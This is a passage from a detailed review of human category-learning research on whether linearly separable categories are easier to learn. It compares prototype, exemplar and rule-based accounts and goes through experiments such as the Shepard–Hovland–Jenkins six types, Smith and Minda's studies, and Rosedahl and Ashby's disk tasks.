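The LS learners gave the expected answers only 53.7 percent of the time, not significantly different from guessing. Of the 144 learners, 55 put 000 in A and 111 in B, as the rule requires, 45 did the opposite, and 44 put both in the same category. The results were no better among the 67 people who had classified every trained item correctly at test. Most people who had mastered the LS structure had apparently not done so by adding up features.

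This is also a problem for exemplar models. In the context model, the probability of putting 000 in A is 1/(1 + s), where s is the similarity that remains after one mismatch. With s = 0.3, as before, this is 0.77, higher than the 0.65 for the studied items. Lowering s, to represent people who tell the items apart more easily, raises the probability further. Levering and colleagues acknowledge that prototype, exemplar and rule-based accounts all made a prediction that failed.

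The 45 people who reversed the expected answers may have learned an odd-or-even rule. Every trained item in A has exactly one feature with the value 1, and every trained item in B has exactly two. Putting items with an odd number of 1s in A and those with an even number in B therefore sorts all six items as well as the two-out-of-three rule does, but it puts 000 in B and 111 in A. The odd-or-even rule is NLS, so people could sort the LS training items correctly using a rule that no weighted sum could implement. The experiment does not show whether anyone did.

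In another test of whether people form prototypes, LS learners in the poster's study judged whether a trained member of a category or its unseen prototype was more typical. Of 69 people, 36 mostly chose the trained item and 20 mostly chose the prototype. The two groups had learned the categories equally well. People may have interpreted "typical" as "familiar", which would favor the items they had seen, but at least half of them gave no sign of having formed a prototype.

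The NLS group did little better on the same two new items, where 56 percent of its answers matched those predicted by similarity. Levering and colleagues describe this as reliably above chance, but the t statistic they report, 16.4, is about what a comparison with zero would give. A comparison with 50 percent, using the reported average and spread, gives a t of about 1.8, just short of the conventional threshold for significance. So there is no firm evidence that either group generalized to the new items.

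### Which models reproduced the NLS advantage

Levering and colleagues tested four models. ALCOVE, SUSTAIN and DIVA reproduced the NLS advantage, but the prototype version of ALCOVE did not. Each model had four adjustable settings, and the researchers searched a wide grid of values for the best match to human accuracy.

SUSTAIN represents a category by one or more clusters of similar items. Love, Medin and Gureckis, in *SUSTAIN*, illustrate the need for more than one with spoons, which tend to be either large and wooden or small and made of steel. A single average spoon would lie between the two kinds and represent neither well. The model therefore starts simply and adds clusters as it needs them:

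- It begins with one cluster.
- When a new item appears, the clusters compete, and the closest one determines the predicted category.
- If the prediction is right, the winning cluster moves toward the item.
- If the prediction is wrong, the model creates a new cluster centered on the item.

For example, a model with one cluster for small birds and another for four-legged mammals would at first classify a bat as a bird. After learning that a bat is a mammal, the model would create a separate cluster for bats. SUSTAIN also learns to give more weight to features that match consistently within clusters. Depending on the categories, its clusters can resemble a prototype, a set of individual examples or a mixture of the two.

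This explains why the NLS structure is easier for SUSTAIN. In that structure, 001 and 011 can form a cluster defined by a first digit of 0 and a third digit of 1, and no member of B has both. In the LS structure, any two members of a category share only one feature. For instance, 010 and 001 both start with 0, but so does 011, which belongs to B, so a cluster of 010 and 001 also attracts 011.

DIVA, short for "divergent autoencoder", is a neural network that reproduces each item's features after passing them through a hidden layer. It does not compare items with stored points. Both categories share the hidden layer, but each has its own set of output units, which is trained to reproduce the members of that category. To classify an item, the network reproduces it with both sets of output units. The smaller the error for a category, the more likely the model is to choose it.

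DIVA reproduces a feature more accurately when the category members that share it have similar hidden-layer activations. In the LS structure, the two members of A that share any given feature always differ on the other two, so the network has to give similar activations to quite dissimilar items. This is easier in the NLS structure, where 001 and 011 share two features and differ on only one. DIVA learns by back-propagation, yet it learns the NLS structure more easily. The bias toward linear boundaries in earlier networks therefore depends on what the network has to learn as well as on back-propagation, since DIVA learns to reproduce the items in each category instead of learning a boundary between them.

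The prototype version of ALCOVE failed partly because the prototypes lie some distance from the items they represent. The model needed very broad generalization to learn anything, and at most settings it performed at chance even on the linearly separable structure.

The other three models never produced an LS advantage, so finding one in the human data would have counted against all of them. Their success is therefore not just a result of flexible settings. But all three predict an NLS advantage, so finding one does not help to choose among them. Learned attention seems to have contributed little. In the poster, the version of ALCOVE that best matched the earlier sample had an attention learning rate of zero, so its NLS advantage came entirely from similarity and learned associations. These comparisons used group averages, and Levering and colleagues left detailed fits to individual learners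 and items for later work.

### How far the result extends

Levering and colleagues limit their conclusion to the materials and category structures they used. They list conditions under which earlier studies found better learning of LS categories, including more distinct categories, more than two categories, more examples in each, features with more than two values, instructions that encourage people to combine features, and tasks other than classification. They add that those studies arguably lacked the same control over similarity.

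Smith, Murray and Minda, in *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997), objected that most research on the constraint had used small, poorly differentiated categories. The replication has the same limitation, with three members in each category and a structure ratio of 1.25. Levering and colleagues found that resemblances between the items affected learning, so their participants did more than memorize labels. But even a person who forms a general idea of a category can easily remember two exceptions among six figures, which would be much harder with dozens of items.

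## Short rules as a rival explanation of difficulty

In the replication, people learned the non-linearly separable (NLS) structure more easily than its linearly separable (LS) counterpart. Members of the same category resemble each other more closely in the NLS structure, but it also has a shorter defining rule. People may have done better on it because they look for rules and find the short ones first. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from six classification problems that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins introduced in 1961. Among these, people usually learn exclusive-or (XOR) faster than the LS category whose members have at least two of three characteristic features.

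### The six types

There are 70 ways to divide the eight combinations of three two-valued features into two categories of four. These form only six types, because many of the 70 differ only in which feature plays which role. Sorting by size and sorting by shape, for example, are both Type I. The table shows one version of each type, with error rates from the six-problem experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues.

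| Type | Items in category A | Separability | Items that the best weighted sum sorts correctly | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | LS | 8 of 8 | 1.0% |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | NLS | 6 of 8 | 3.2% |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | NLS | 7 of 8 | 6.1% |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | LS | 8 of 8 | 6.5% |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | NLS | 7 of 8 | 7.5% |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | NLS | 6 of 8 | 14.3% |

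Type II is XOR with an irrelevant third feature. An item belongs to A if its first two digits match and to B if they differ. Type IV is the two-out-of-three problem.

The error rates look low because they are averages over 400 trials, and every trial after a student reached the criterion counts as correct. They amount to about 13 errors per student on Type II and 26 on Type IV. The gap opened early. Students answered wrongly 38 percent of the time on Type II and 42 percent on Type IV in the first 16 trials, then 16 and 30 percent in the next 16.

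Students made significantly fewer errors on Type II than on Type IV, but they could ignore one feature in Type II. Types III and V are a fairer comparison because, like Type IV, they require attention to every feature. Students found Types III, IV and V about equally hard, so separability gave Type IV no clear advantage.

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had tested only six people, so their result needed repeating. *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) lists many studies that replicated or re-examined the order of difficulty, and several that did not clearly separate some of the types. Type I is reliably the easiest and Type VI the hardest, but the order of the others is less stable.

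### Counting the length of a rule

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of a concept is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest and/or/not formula that picks it out. The length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature, and "not" adds nothing. Let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third digits are 1. A formula that simply lists the four members of A mentions three features for each, or 12 in total. The question is how much shorter it can get:

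- **Type I:** All four members start with 0, and no other item does. The formula is "not a", with a length of 1.
- **Type II:** The items 000 and 001 differ only in the third digit, so "not a and not b" covers both. In the same way, "a and b" covers 110 and 111. Joining the two with "or" gives a length of 4.
- **Type IV:** Feldman's formula is "(not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and not c)", with a length of 6. A shorter one is "(not a and (not b or not c)) or (not b and not c)", with a length of 5.

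In either version, the Type IV formula is longer than the Type II formula, which fits the classic result that Type IV is harder to learn. The calculation doesn't use linear separability. A linearly separable category can have a very short formula, like Type I, or a fairly long one, like Type IV.

Feldman scored the six types at 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty exactly. But Feldman simplified the formulas with techniques such as factoring, which do not always find the shortest one. Type III can also be written as "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)", which has a length of only 4. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) note in *REFRESH* that later counts therefore give Types II and III the same complexity, although people usually find Type II easier. In the experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues, students made nearly twice as many errors on Type III as on Type II.

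A rule's difficulty may depend on how many different features it uses as well as on its length. The Type II formula uses two features twice each, while the Type III formula uses all three. Nosofsky and colleagues describe a similar problem with the network that has an input for each combination of features. The network learned Type III faster than Type II because three pairs of feature values reliably signal category A in Type III, but only two do in Type II. Both pairs in Type II involve the same two features, however, so people can ignore the third.

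Feldman went beyond the original six types and tested all 41 possible concepts with three or four features and two to four members. Participants studied imaginary amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. They saw all the members and non-members of a species together for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba one at a time. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and it was higher when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. This strongly supports a measure with no adjustable settings, but Feldman did not compare its predictions with those of similarity or separability.

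Boolean complexity also depends on which logical operators the formulas can use. "An odd number of 1s" is a short phrase in English, but writing it with only "and", "or" and "not" takes ten mentions of features. Of the participants who learned Type VI in Morgan and Johansen's second experiment, 21 percent clearly described an odd-or-even rule. The formula overstates how complicated the category was for them.

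### Rules and the items that break them

RULEX is a formal model of the idea that people adopt a simple rule and memorize the items that break it. As Sanborn and colleagues explain, the learner in this model first tries rules about one feature, then rules that combine features, and finally stores exceptions if needed. These exceptions break the learner's own rule, so they may differ from the exception items defined earlier.

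In Types III, IV and V, a rule about one feature correctly sorts six of the eight items, leaving two to memorize. This could explain why people find the three types about equally hard even though only Type IV is linearly separable. In Type II, no single feature helps, so the learner has to move on to a rule about two features. Nosofsky and colleagues found that students made the most errors on the two exceptions to the only useful one-feature rule in Type V. But the exemplar model ALCOVE and the other models they tested also predicted this.

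For the three-against-three structures, the simplest version of this account predicts no difference. Every one-feature rule fails for two of the six items in both structures, so learners would have the same amount to memorize. The NLS structure has an advantage only if people go on to look for a more complete rule. They can then classify every item by checking two features:

- If the third digit is 0, the second digit decides. Answer A for 0 and B for 1.
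- If the third digit is 1, the first digit decides. Answer A for 0 and B for 1.

The LS structure has no equivalent shortcut. Whichever feature people check first, four of the six items require them to check all three.

Boolean complexity also favors the NLS structure. Rosedahl and Ashby give it a score of 5, compared with 8 for the LS structure. However, these scores come from formulas that exclude 000 and 111 from category A, and participants did not see either item during training. They could have reached perfect accuracy in training with any rule that sorts the six trained items correctly. If a formula may put the two missing items in either category, the shortest has length 4 for the NLS structure and 5 for the LS structure, which reduces the difference from 3 to 1.

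Adding 000 to A and 111 to B turns the LS structure into Type IV and the NLS structure into a version of Type III. Students made almost the same number of errors on those two types, yet Levering and colleagues found an NLS advantage with six items. A likely reason is that 000 and 111 are the easiest items in Type IV, because they never break a one-feature rule. Type III has four such items, and two remain when 000 and 111 are removed. With s = 0.3, the context model similarly predicts nearly equal average accuracy for the full types (0.71 for Type III and 0.72 for Type IV) but an NLS advantage for the six-item versions (0.71 and 0.65). The NLS advantage may therefore depend partly on leaving out the most typical members of the LS categories.

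### Telling short rules from similarity

Rule length and similarity both predict an NLS advantage for the six-item structures, so choosing between them requires other data. Rosedahl and Ashby suggest varying the items more along a dimension irrelevant to category membership. This leaves the best rule unchanged but makes members of the same category less similar, so only a similarity account predicts slower learning.

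Another approach is to keep the structures and make the features hard to attend to separately. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, taught the six types to 288 students using color patches that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. From easiest to hardest, the order was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Students made significantly fewer errors on Types III and IV than on Type II, but the difference between Types V and II was not significant. The formulas were the same as before, so their length alone can't explain the change. ALCOVE reproduced the new order and accounted for 94 percent of the variation in error rates. It fit best with no attention learning, as expected if people could not easily pick out one dimension of a color.

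This result also fits the linear separability constraint. The best weighted sum of features sorts all eight items correctly in Types I and IV, seven in Types III and V, and six in Types II and VI. The order of difficulty for colors exactly follows these maximum scores. People who added up features would therefore have found the types hard in much the same order as people who compared items with remembered examples.

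The three-against-three structures would be a better test with colors, because people can't attend to the features of a color separately. If the NLS advantage comes from short rules, it should shrink or disappear, but if it comes from similarity, it should remain. If people add up features when they can't find a rule, the LS structure should become easier.

Individual learning curves provide another kind of evidence, because people should improve suddenly if they discover a rule and more slowly if they gradually memorize the items. Morgan and Johansen fitted a curve to each learner's accuracy and found that most people who learned Type II by classification improved very abruptly. In the second experiment, 64 percent of those who learned their categories also described a rule that sorted every item correctly. An exemplar model could produce similarly abrupt learning through a sudden shift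 of attention, but the descriptions make rules the more natural explanation for Type II.

### When the Type II advantage disappears

A short rule only helps people who find it, and the classic experiments made the rule easy to find by using familiar features such as shape and size. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, taught Types I, II and IV to 109 students using squares with less familiar features. The squares varied in border color, in whether their texture was smooth or dotted, and in whether they had a diagonal line. Average accuracy during training was 71 percent on Type II and 72 percent on Type IV. More students reached the criterion on Type II (44 percent, compared with 26 percent on Type IV), but the difference was not significant. Training lasted at most 72 trials, so a Type II advantage might have appeared with more training. Still,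 students averaged 95 percent on Type I, which shows that they could readily use at least one of the features by itself.

In 2013, Kurtz and four colleagues found that several changes to the experiment altered how Type II compared with the other types. According to Morgan and Johansen, Kurtz's group argued that learning depends partly on how easily people can name the feature values. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment from this work in which people learned Type I quickly but showed no Type II advantage, even though the features were separable. So a feature can be easy to attend to on its own without being easy to combine with another in a rule.

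Morgan and Johansen's own experiments support part of this explanation. They first used rocket ships that differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size, which are all differences in size, and people learned poorly. They then changed the features to stripe color, cone shape and wing width, and gave the categories shorter names. Performance on Type II improved significantly, while the improvement on Type V fell just short of significance. Nameable features seem to help people learn, but they were not enough to produce the classic order, because people still did not learn Type II significantly better than Type V.

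The order of difficulty also depends on the task. Kurtz reports an experiment by Love (2002) in which people rated how pleasant the items were and learned the categories only incidentally. Type IV was easier than Type II, which was as hard as Type VI. People who are not trying to classify have little reason to look for a rule, so if the Type II advantage comes from rules, it should disappear.

After training, Kurtz's students also rated how similar the squares looked. Matches on each of the three features counted about equally. If the students had learned Type II by attending more to the two relevant features, a match on either of those should have counted for more than a match on the irrelevant one. A match on both relevant features together predicted the ratings better than a match on any single feature, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.40 to 0.45. Kurtz concluded that people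 had recoded the items, for example by treating a combination of texture and diagonal as a unit. Such recoding is closer to learning a rule than to the shift of attention in ALCOVE.

In a second experiment, Kurtz used 24 squares with five features. People were more likely to master XOR than a family-resemblance category, in which each item has most of the category's typical features, but they made more errors while learning XOR. When Kurtz left out the borderline items, which had only three of the five typical features, the family-resemblance category became easier than XOR. Type IV also has many borderline items, since six of its eight items have only two of the three typical features.

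### XOR learning in monkeys and humans

If humans do better on Type II because they put rules into words, animals should not share the advantage. *Pigeon category learning* (2019) notes that researchers have come to treat strong human performance on Type II as the hallmark of rule use. In *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, J. David Smith and colleagues gave monkeys the six problems to find out whether language or consciousness lets humans categorize in ways that animals cannot. The University at Buffalo announced their findings under the title *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004).

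In other experiments, the two species performed more alike. Researchers trained rhesus monkeys and humans on three versions of an XOR category task, which differed in how many dimensions the items had. Both species had substantial difficulty and kept making errors in all three versions. The researchers concluded that a linear separability constraint affects how both monkeys and humans learn XOR categories, and that humans sometimes overcome it by using language.

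This conclusion seems to conflict with the experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues, in which all 40 students given Type II reached the criterion. But those students saw squares and triangles with easy-to-name features. The researchers also encouraged them to look for rules by telling them that the second problem would have its own "relevant rule and dimensions". The order of difficulty was the same on the first problem, however. When features are harder to name, or when people have no reason to look for a rule, they may learn XOR in much the same way as monkeys do.

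Studies of children fit this explanation. Sanborn and colleagues report that children aged 3, 5 and 8 all did worse than adults on Type II, although the 3-year-olds did as well as adults on Type IV and the 5- and 8-year-olds matched adults on Type I. Morgan and Johansen cite a study in which children learned Type II better after a naming task. Instructions might help similarly, but only when people can use them. In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) found that knowing the best strategy helped people learn categories based on a verbal rule, but not categories that require integrating dimensions in a way that is hard to describe.

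Difficulty with XOR is weak evidence that monkeys or humans add up features. Each item in XOR has close neighbors in the other category, so the context model also does worse on Type II than on Type IV unless attention moves away from the irrelevant feature. If a monkey learned the linearly separable three-against-three structure faster than the nonlinearly separable one, that would be better evidence for a constraint, because similarity predicts the opposite.

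## Larger and continuous categories, where separability sometimes helps

Most of the comparisons so far used categories with only three or four members. Smith and Minda argue that people in such experiments may learn a separate label for each item without any sense that the items form categories. This is more likely when the same few items keep reappearing and the members of a category barely resemble one another. Studies with larger categories, or with features that vary continuously, have more often found that people learn linearly separable (LS) categories more easily than non-linearly separable (NLS) ones. But many of these studies did not control for other differences between the categories, and two that closely matched similarity had conflicting results.

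### Categories with seven members

*Straight talk about linear separability* repeated earlier experiments with larger and more distinct categories, and Smith and Minda used the same structures a year later. The items were six-letter nonsense words, and each letter position was a feature with two possible values. For some participants, the prototypes of the two categories were "gafuzi" and "wysero", which differ in every position. The other words mixed letters from both prototypes.

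| Members of each category | LS structure | NLS structure |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype itself | 1 | 1 |
| Share five letters with their own prototype | 2 | 5 |
| Share four letters with their own prototype | 4 | 0 |
| Share one letter with their own prototype (exception items) | 0 | 1 |

In the NLS structure, "gafuri" and "wysezo" are both in the same category as "gafuzi", although they differ from each other in every position. The other category also contains such a pair, so no weighted sum can sort every word correctly, just as in the three-member structure.

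Smith and Minda matched the two structures on average similarity and on how well each letter position predicted the category. Both had a structure ratio of 1.83. Leaving out each word's match with itself lowers the ratio only to about 1.66, compared with 0.75 in the three-member structures, so members of these larger categories do look more like one another than like members of the other category.

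In the first experiment, 32 students each learned one structure over 392 trials. By the end, the LS group was correct 84 percent of the time and the NLS group 81 percent. In the second experiment, another 32 students had 560 trials, and the LS group reached 89 percent and the NLS group 86 percent. Smith and Minda, who were studying how people learned, report no test of these three-point differences. With 16 people in each group, differences this small are weak evidence for an LS advantage.

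Rosedahl and Ashby count the 1997 paper among the studies that found the two kinds of category equally difficult. But they add that its participants did poorly on the exception items, which suggests that people may have been adding up features even when this gave wrong answers.

### What people did with the exceptions

Smith and Minda's second experiment shows this most clearly. Early in training, people in the NLS group quickly improved on the prototypes but not on the exceptions. They put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary members in the right one. This lasted for more than 200 trials, during which each exception appeared over 16 times and the computer corrected every mistake. People were in effect learning a linearly separable version of the categories, in which the two exceptions had swapped places.

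Participants eventually learned the exceptions. From about the sixth of ten 56-trial blocks, their accuracy on prototypes and exceptions was beyond what the prototype model could produce with any parameter setting. The results contradict the claim that people cannot learn NLS categories, but they support the idea of a bias toward linear solutions early in learning.

Smith and Minda tracked the change by fitting a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's answers in each stretch of trials. They measured misfit as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed accuracy across the 14 words. For the NLS group, the prototype model's average misfit was 0.47 in the first three stretches, compared with 0.56 for the exemplar model. In the last three, the prototype model's misfit rose to 0.65 and the exemplar model's fell to 0.30.

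The prototype model's early advantage of 0.09 is as large as one would expect if everyone had relied on prototypes. When Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes, the model's advantage was about 0.07. Even the correct model fits imperfectly, because four answers per word give only a rough estimate of accuracy.

Fitting the models to each participant separately also affected the results. Smith and Minda report that in the 1997 study, the prototype model better described about half the participants in the later part of training, and the exemplar model better described the other half. Averaging everyone's answers before fitting hid the prototype group, because the average resembled neither pattern.

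It is less certain that people were comparing words with a prototype. In the exemplar model that Smith and Minda fitted, the chance of choosing a category equals its share of the total similarity. If a single mismatch reduces similarity to 0.5 and all letters count equally, this model classifies the prototypes correctly 84 percent of the time and the exceptions 42 percent. People showed a larger gap, which no setting of the model came close to matching. Settings that matched people's accuracy on prototypes overestimated their accuracy on exceptions by an average of 44 percentage points.

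But people may choose the more similar category more consistently than its share of the total similarity implies. If we model this by cubing the two similarity totals before comparing them, the same stored examples give 99 percent accuracy on prototypes and 27 percent on exceptions. An exemplar model with this added flexibility can therefore also put exceptions in the wrong category early in learning.

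Simple rules could produce a similar pattern. A person who looks at only one letter position always classifies the prototypes correctly, but misclassifies both exceptions if it is one of four of the six positions, and one exception if it is either of the other two. Smith and Minda tested rules about one or two letters and found that they fit far worse than prototypes did. However, the comparison put the one-letter rules at a disadvantage because it didn't allow for guessing or slips in applying them, while the prototype model allowed for guessing.

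More recent work also gives reason for caution about prototypes. *Combination and Differentiation Theories of Categorization* (2025) used participants' own descriptions to find out how many features they had considered. Relatively few participants categorized by overall similarity, even when they learned the categories by observation instead of by deliberate classification.

Other animals also have trouble with exceptions. According to *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* (2016), pigeons that learned categories of colored circles that included exceptions showed a bias similar to that of the monkeys in the XOR experiments.

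### Did category size make the difference?

Smith and Minda ran a third experiment with two structures that Medin and Schwanenflugel had used in 1981. These had four features and four members per category, with structure ratios of about 1.2. The prototype model never had an advantage, even at the start. People improved on prototypes and exceptions together, as they would if they were gradually memorizing all the items.

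Smith and Minda then repeated both NLS conditions with drawings of bugs that differed in features such as body length, head shape and eye color. The prototype model again fit better early on with six features and seven members, and the exemplar model again fit better overall with four features and four members.

They also fitted a model in which people sometimes guess, sometimes compare the item with a prototype and sometimes recall its label from memory. For the larger NLS categories, prototype use was the main process until about trial 400, when memorization overtook it. It was never the main process for the small NLS categories.

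The larger categories had more members and more features than the small ones, and were more distinct. Over 560 trials, each item in the larger categories appeared 40 times, compared with 70 times for each item in the small ones. Smith and Minda acknowledge that any of these differences could have delayed memorization, so their experiments do not show that size caused the delay.

The small categories in the third experiment also produced a surprising gap: the LS group was correct on 93 percent of the last 56 trials and the NLS group on only 82 percent. In 1981, people who learned the same two structures with geometric figures made fewer errors on the NLS one. Nonsense words may encourage a different way of learning, but the groups were small, and the 16 people who learned the same NLS structure with bugs reached 91 percent. Because the gap depends so much on the materials or the participants,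 it is weak evidence about separability.

### Four categories at once

Blair and Homa (2001) varied category size more directly. Participants learned four categories of either three or nine patterns each, which were either linearly separable or not. The researchers kept the overall category structure equivalent, and participants learned the linearly separable categories more easily. When the categories were large, more participants behaved as if they could use only linear boundaries. An exemplar model could not account for many of the results, and Blair and Homa concluded that people categorize in more than one way.

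This is the most direct evidence that the number of members matters. It fits the memorization objection because a person can remember 12 patterns individually much more easily than 36.

Rosedahl and Ashby object that using four categories complicates the meaning of linear separability. If four categories lie in a row along a single dimension, a cutoff can separate any two of them, but no single cutoff separates a middle category from the other three. The categories are therefore linearly separable if the learner compares them in pairs, but not if the learner tests each against all the rest.

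Rosedahl and Ashby still take the result seriously because of the task, which they describe as prototype distortion. In this kind of task, researchers create the members of a category by randomly altering one pattern. In the best-known version, the pattern is an arrangement of seven or nine dots, and researchers move every dot slightly to create each member. With nine dots, the patterns vary on 18 continuous dimensions.

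Prototypes may be more useful in such tasks because a point can have far more close neighbors when there are many dimensions. On a line, only two items can be the same distance from a prototype and at least that far from one another. In eight dimensions, 240 items can meet these conditions, and in 24 dimensions, 196,560 can. Random distortions are therefore more likely to produce many members that closely resemble the prototype but are not close copies of one another.

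Rosedahl and Ashby suggest that repeated exposure to such patterns may make similar ones easier to process, through a different memory system from those people use to find rules or learn responses by practice. They consider an LS advantage in this kind of task plausible but unconfirmed.

### Dimensions that vary continuously

With continuous features, researchers can draw boundaries of any shape and show new items on every trial, so people can't memorize individual items. But researchers also have to consider optimal accuracy, the score of someone who uses the best possible rule. When categories overlap, this score is below 100% because some items are more typical of another category than of their own.

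In *Striatal contributions to category learning*, Maddox and Filoteo (2001) had people with Parkinson's disease and matched controls learn categories whose best boundary was either linear or nonlinear. The patients performed normally when the boundary was linear, but when it was nonlinear they were less accurate than the controls, learned the rule less well and applied it less consistently.

Rosedahl and Ashby cite this study as evidence that nonlinear categories are harder to learn, but they point out that optimal accuracy differed between the conditions. Scores could therefore have differed because of the maximum possible accuracy instead of how well people had learned. The patients' difficulties are also inconclusive, because if the nonlinear task was harder for any reason, it could have revealed a learning problem that the easier task did not.

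*Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (2021) describes an experiment that comes closer to solving this problem. The highest achievable accuracy was 93 percent on the linear tasks and 95 percent on the nonlinear ones. Participants averaged 73.5 percent on the linear tasks and 58.9 percent on the nonlinear ones, a much larger gap than in any of the studies with seven-member categories. However, everyone did the nonlinear tasks first. The researchers acknowledge that this practice may have improved performance on the linear tasks, and they suggest giving each participant only one task.

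Conaway and Kurtz (2015), in *Exemplar models can't see the forest for the trees*, controlled similarity instead. In this matched-distance experiment, mentioned earlier, people learned eight examples placed on a nine-by-nine grid. All three category structures required attention to both dimensions. Participants who learned the structure with a straight diagonal boundary did better on both the training examples and new ones.

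Conaway and Kurtz think that ALCOVE failed to reproduce this result because the matched distances made it learn all three structures at the same speed. DIVA, the network that learns to reproduce the members of each category, fit the data well. DIVA does not work by finding a linear boundary, so its success suggests that the diagonal structure may have been easier because of some regularity within its categories rather than because a line could separate them. The publication is a one-paragraph abstract without group sizes or accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the advantage was.

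### A test matched on predicted difficulty

Rosedahl and Ashby designed their first experiment to isolate linear separability. They divided 120 students equally among three pairs of categories, and each student completed 600 trials with feedback. The items were disks with stripes that varied in width and angle. The best strategy was to combine width and angle, but people find this strategy almost impossible to put into words because the two have no common unit. Psychologists call this an information-integration task.

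The three pairs of categories differed in shape when plotted by width and angle:

- In the short LS condition, each category filled a straight band 50 units long, and a diagonal gap separated the two bands.
- In the long LS condition, the bands were 80 units long, with the same width and the same gap.
- In the NLS condition, the bands followed a curve, and the boundary between them was 90 units long.

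A perfect learner could reach the same accuracy in the short LS and NLS conditions, and the empty gap was equally wide in both. Rosedahl and Ashby also matched the two conditions on the Striatal Difficulty Measure, named after the striatum, a region deep in the brain that they think people use to learn this kind of task.

The measure divides similarity between categories by similarity within them, so a higher score means a harder task. It resembles the inverse of the structure ratio, but similarity depends on how much two items would excite the same cells in the visual part of the brain, not simply on how many features they share. Close neighbors therefore count for much more than distant ones. The shape of the boundary isn't part of the measure. A learner is likely to classify a new disk correctly if it looks like earlier disks from its own category, whether the boundary is straight or curved.

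One setting in the measure determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rosedahl and Ashby used the value that worked best for six earlier studies with similar disks, rather than adjusting it to fit their own results. With that value, the measure explained 93 percent of the variation in final accuracy in the earlier studies. For their own conditions, it gave scores of 0.571 (short LS), 0.574 (NLS) and 0.585 (long LS).

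The results followed this order. In the last 100 trials, the error rate was 23 percent in the short LS condition and 32 percent in the long one. The NLS group performed almost the same as the short LS group and significantly better than the long LS group. The data were 5.9 times more likely under the hypothesis that the short LS and NLS conditions did not differ than under the alternative that Rosedahl and Ashby specified.

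Stretching the categories made the task harder, which is evidence against the idea that people learn by positioning a straight boundary. Longer bands give more information about the slope of the line between them, so they should make such a boundary easier to find. The added difficulty is what one would expect if people judge new items by their resemblance to earlier ones.

The null result is less decisive. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, about the size of the NLS advantage that Levering and colleagues found. Rosedahl and Ashby repeated the analysis with only the 75 people whose answers suggested they were combining width and angle, leaving out those who guessed or used a simple rule. Their accuracy was 85 percent in the short LS condition, 82 percent in the NLS condition and 77 percent in the long LS condition.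 The three-point gap between the short LS and NLS conditions was not significant, but the evidence for no difference was weaker, with a ratio of only 2.27.

Among these 75 people, the measure explained 99 percent of the variation in average error rates across the conditions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only three averages and two of the three predictions were almost the same.

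A second experiment tested whether stretching the categories also makes a task harder when people can use a simple rule. Rosedahl and Ashby rotated the straight categories so that only one dimension mattered, and 80 students learned either short or long versions, with or without a gap. Average accuracy was 94 percent with the gap and 82 percent without it, and the length of the categories made no reliable difference. Boolean complexity would predict this, since the rule stays the same. Similarity within categories therefore seems to matter more when people can't find a rule to use instead.

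### What each comparison matched

The studies that favor LS categories controlled different things, and most left at least one plausible alternative explanation.

| Study | What the researchers matched | Main remaining difficulty | Easier categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Minda, seven-member categories | Average similarity and the usefulness of each letter | Small groups and no reported test of the difference | LS, by three points |
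| Blair and Homa | Overall category structure | Separability is harder to define with four categories | LS |
| Maddox and Filoteo | Patients with controls, but not optimal accuracy across conditions | Different best possible scores | LS |
| *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* | Optimal accuracy, closely | Nonlinear tasks always came first | LS |
| Conaway and Kurtz | Distances within and between categories | No published group sizes or accuracy figures | LS |
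| Rosedahl and Ashby | Predicted difficulty, optimal accuracy and width of the gap | Could miss a moderate difference | No reliable difference |

The conflict between the last two studies is the most informative because both controlled similarity. Rosedahl and Ashby note that exemplar models make essentially the same predictions about difficulty as their measure. If Conaway and Kurtz are right that people learn a diagonal structure better than an exemplar model predicts, the measure should also underestimate how easy such structures are to learn. The short LS group should then have outperformed the NLS group, but it did not reliably do so.

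Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Conaway and Kurtz showed participants the same eight examples repeatedly, so they had time to notice how the examples in a category were arranged. Rosedahl and Ashby sampled their disks from continuous ranges, and people had to respond to items they had not seen. The nonlinear categories may also have differed. A boundary that is a single smooth curve keeps each category in one piece, and a learner who relies on nearby examples can follow it easily. An NLS category that consists of separate clusters could be harder for reasons unrelated to the curvature of its boundary.

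Rosedahl and Ashby limit their conclusion to tasks that people learn through rules or by gradually combining dimensions, and do not extend it to prototype distortion, where Blair and Homa found the advantage for linearly separable categories. A stronger test would give separate groups just two categories of many-dimensional patterns, matched on close resemblances as well as on averages. It would vary only the number of members and whether a weighted sum can separate the categories.

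## How prior knowledge changes which structure is easier

Most of the experiments so far used figures, nonsense words or striped disks, so participants knew nothing about the categories in advance. People usually know what the features of more familiar things mean, and this knowledge can suggest how to use them. Punctuality, care and politeness each count in a job applicant's favor, so it is natural to add them up. A heavy coat is sensible in winter but not in summer, so people have to consider the coat and the season together. Adding features up suits linearly separable (LS) categories, while considering them together suits non-linearly separable (NLS) ones. The same abstract structure may therefore be easy to learn with one set of features and hard with another.

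### Hints about hammers and house painters

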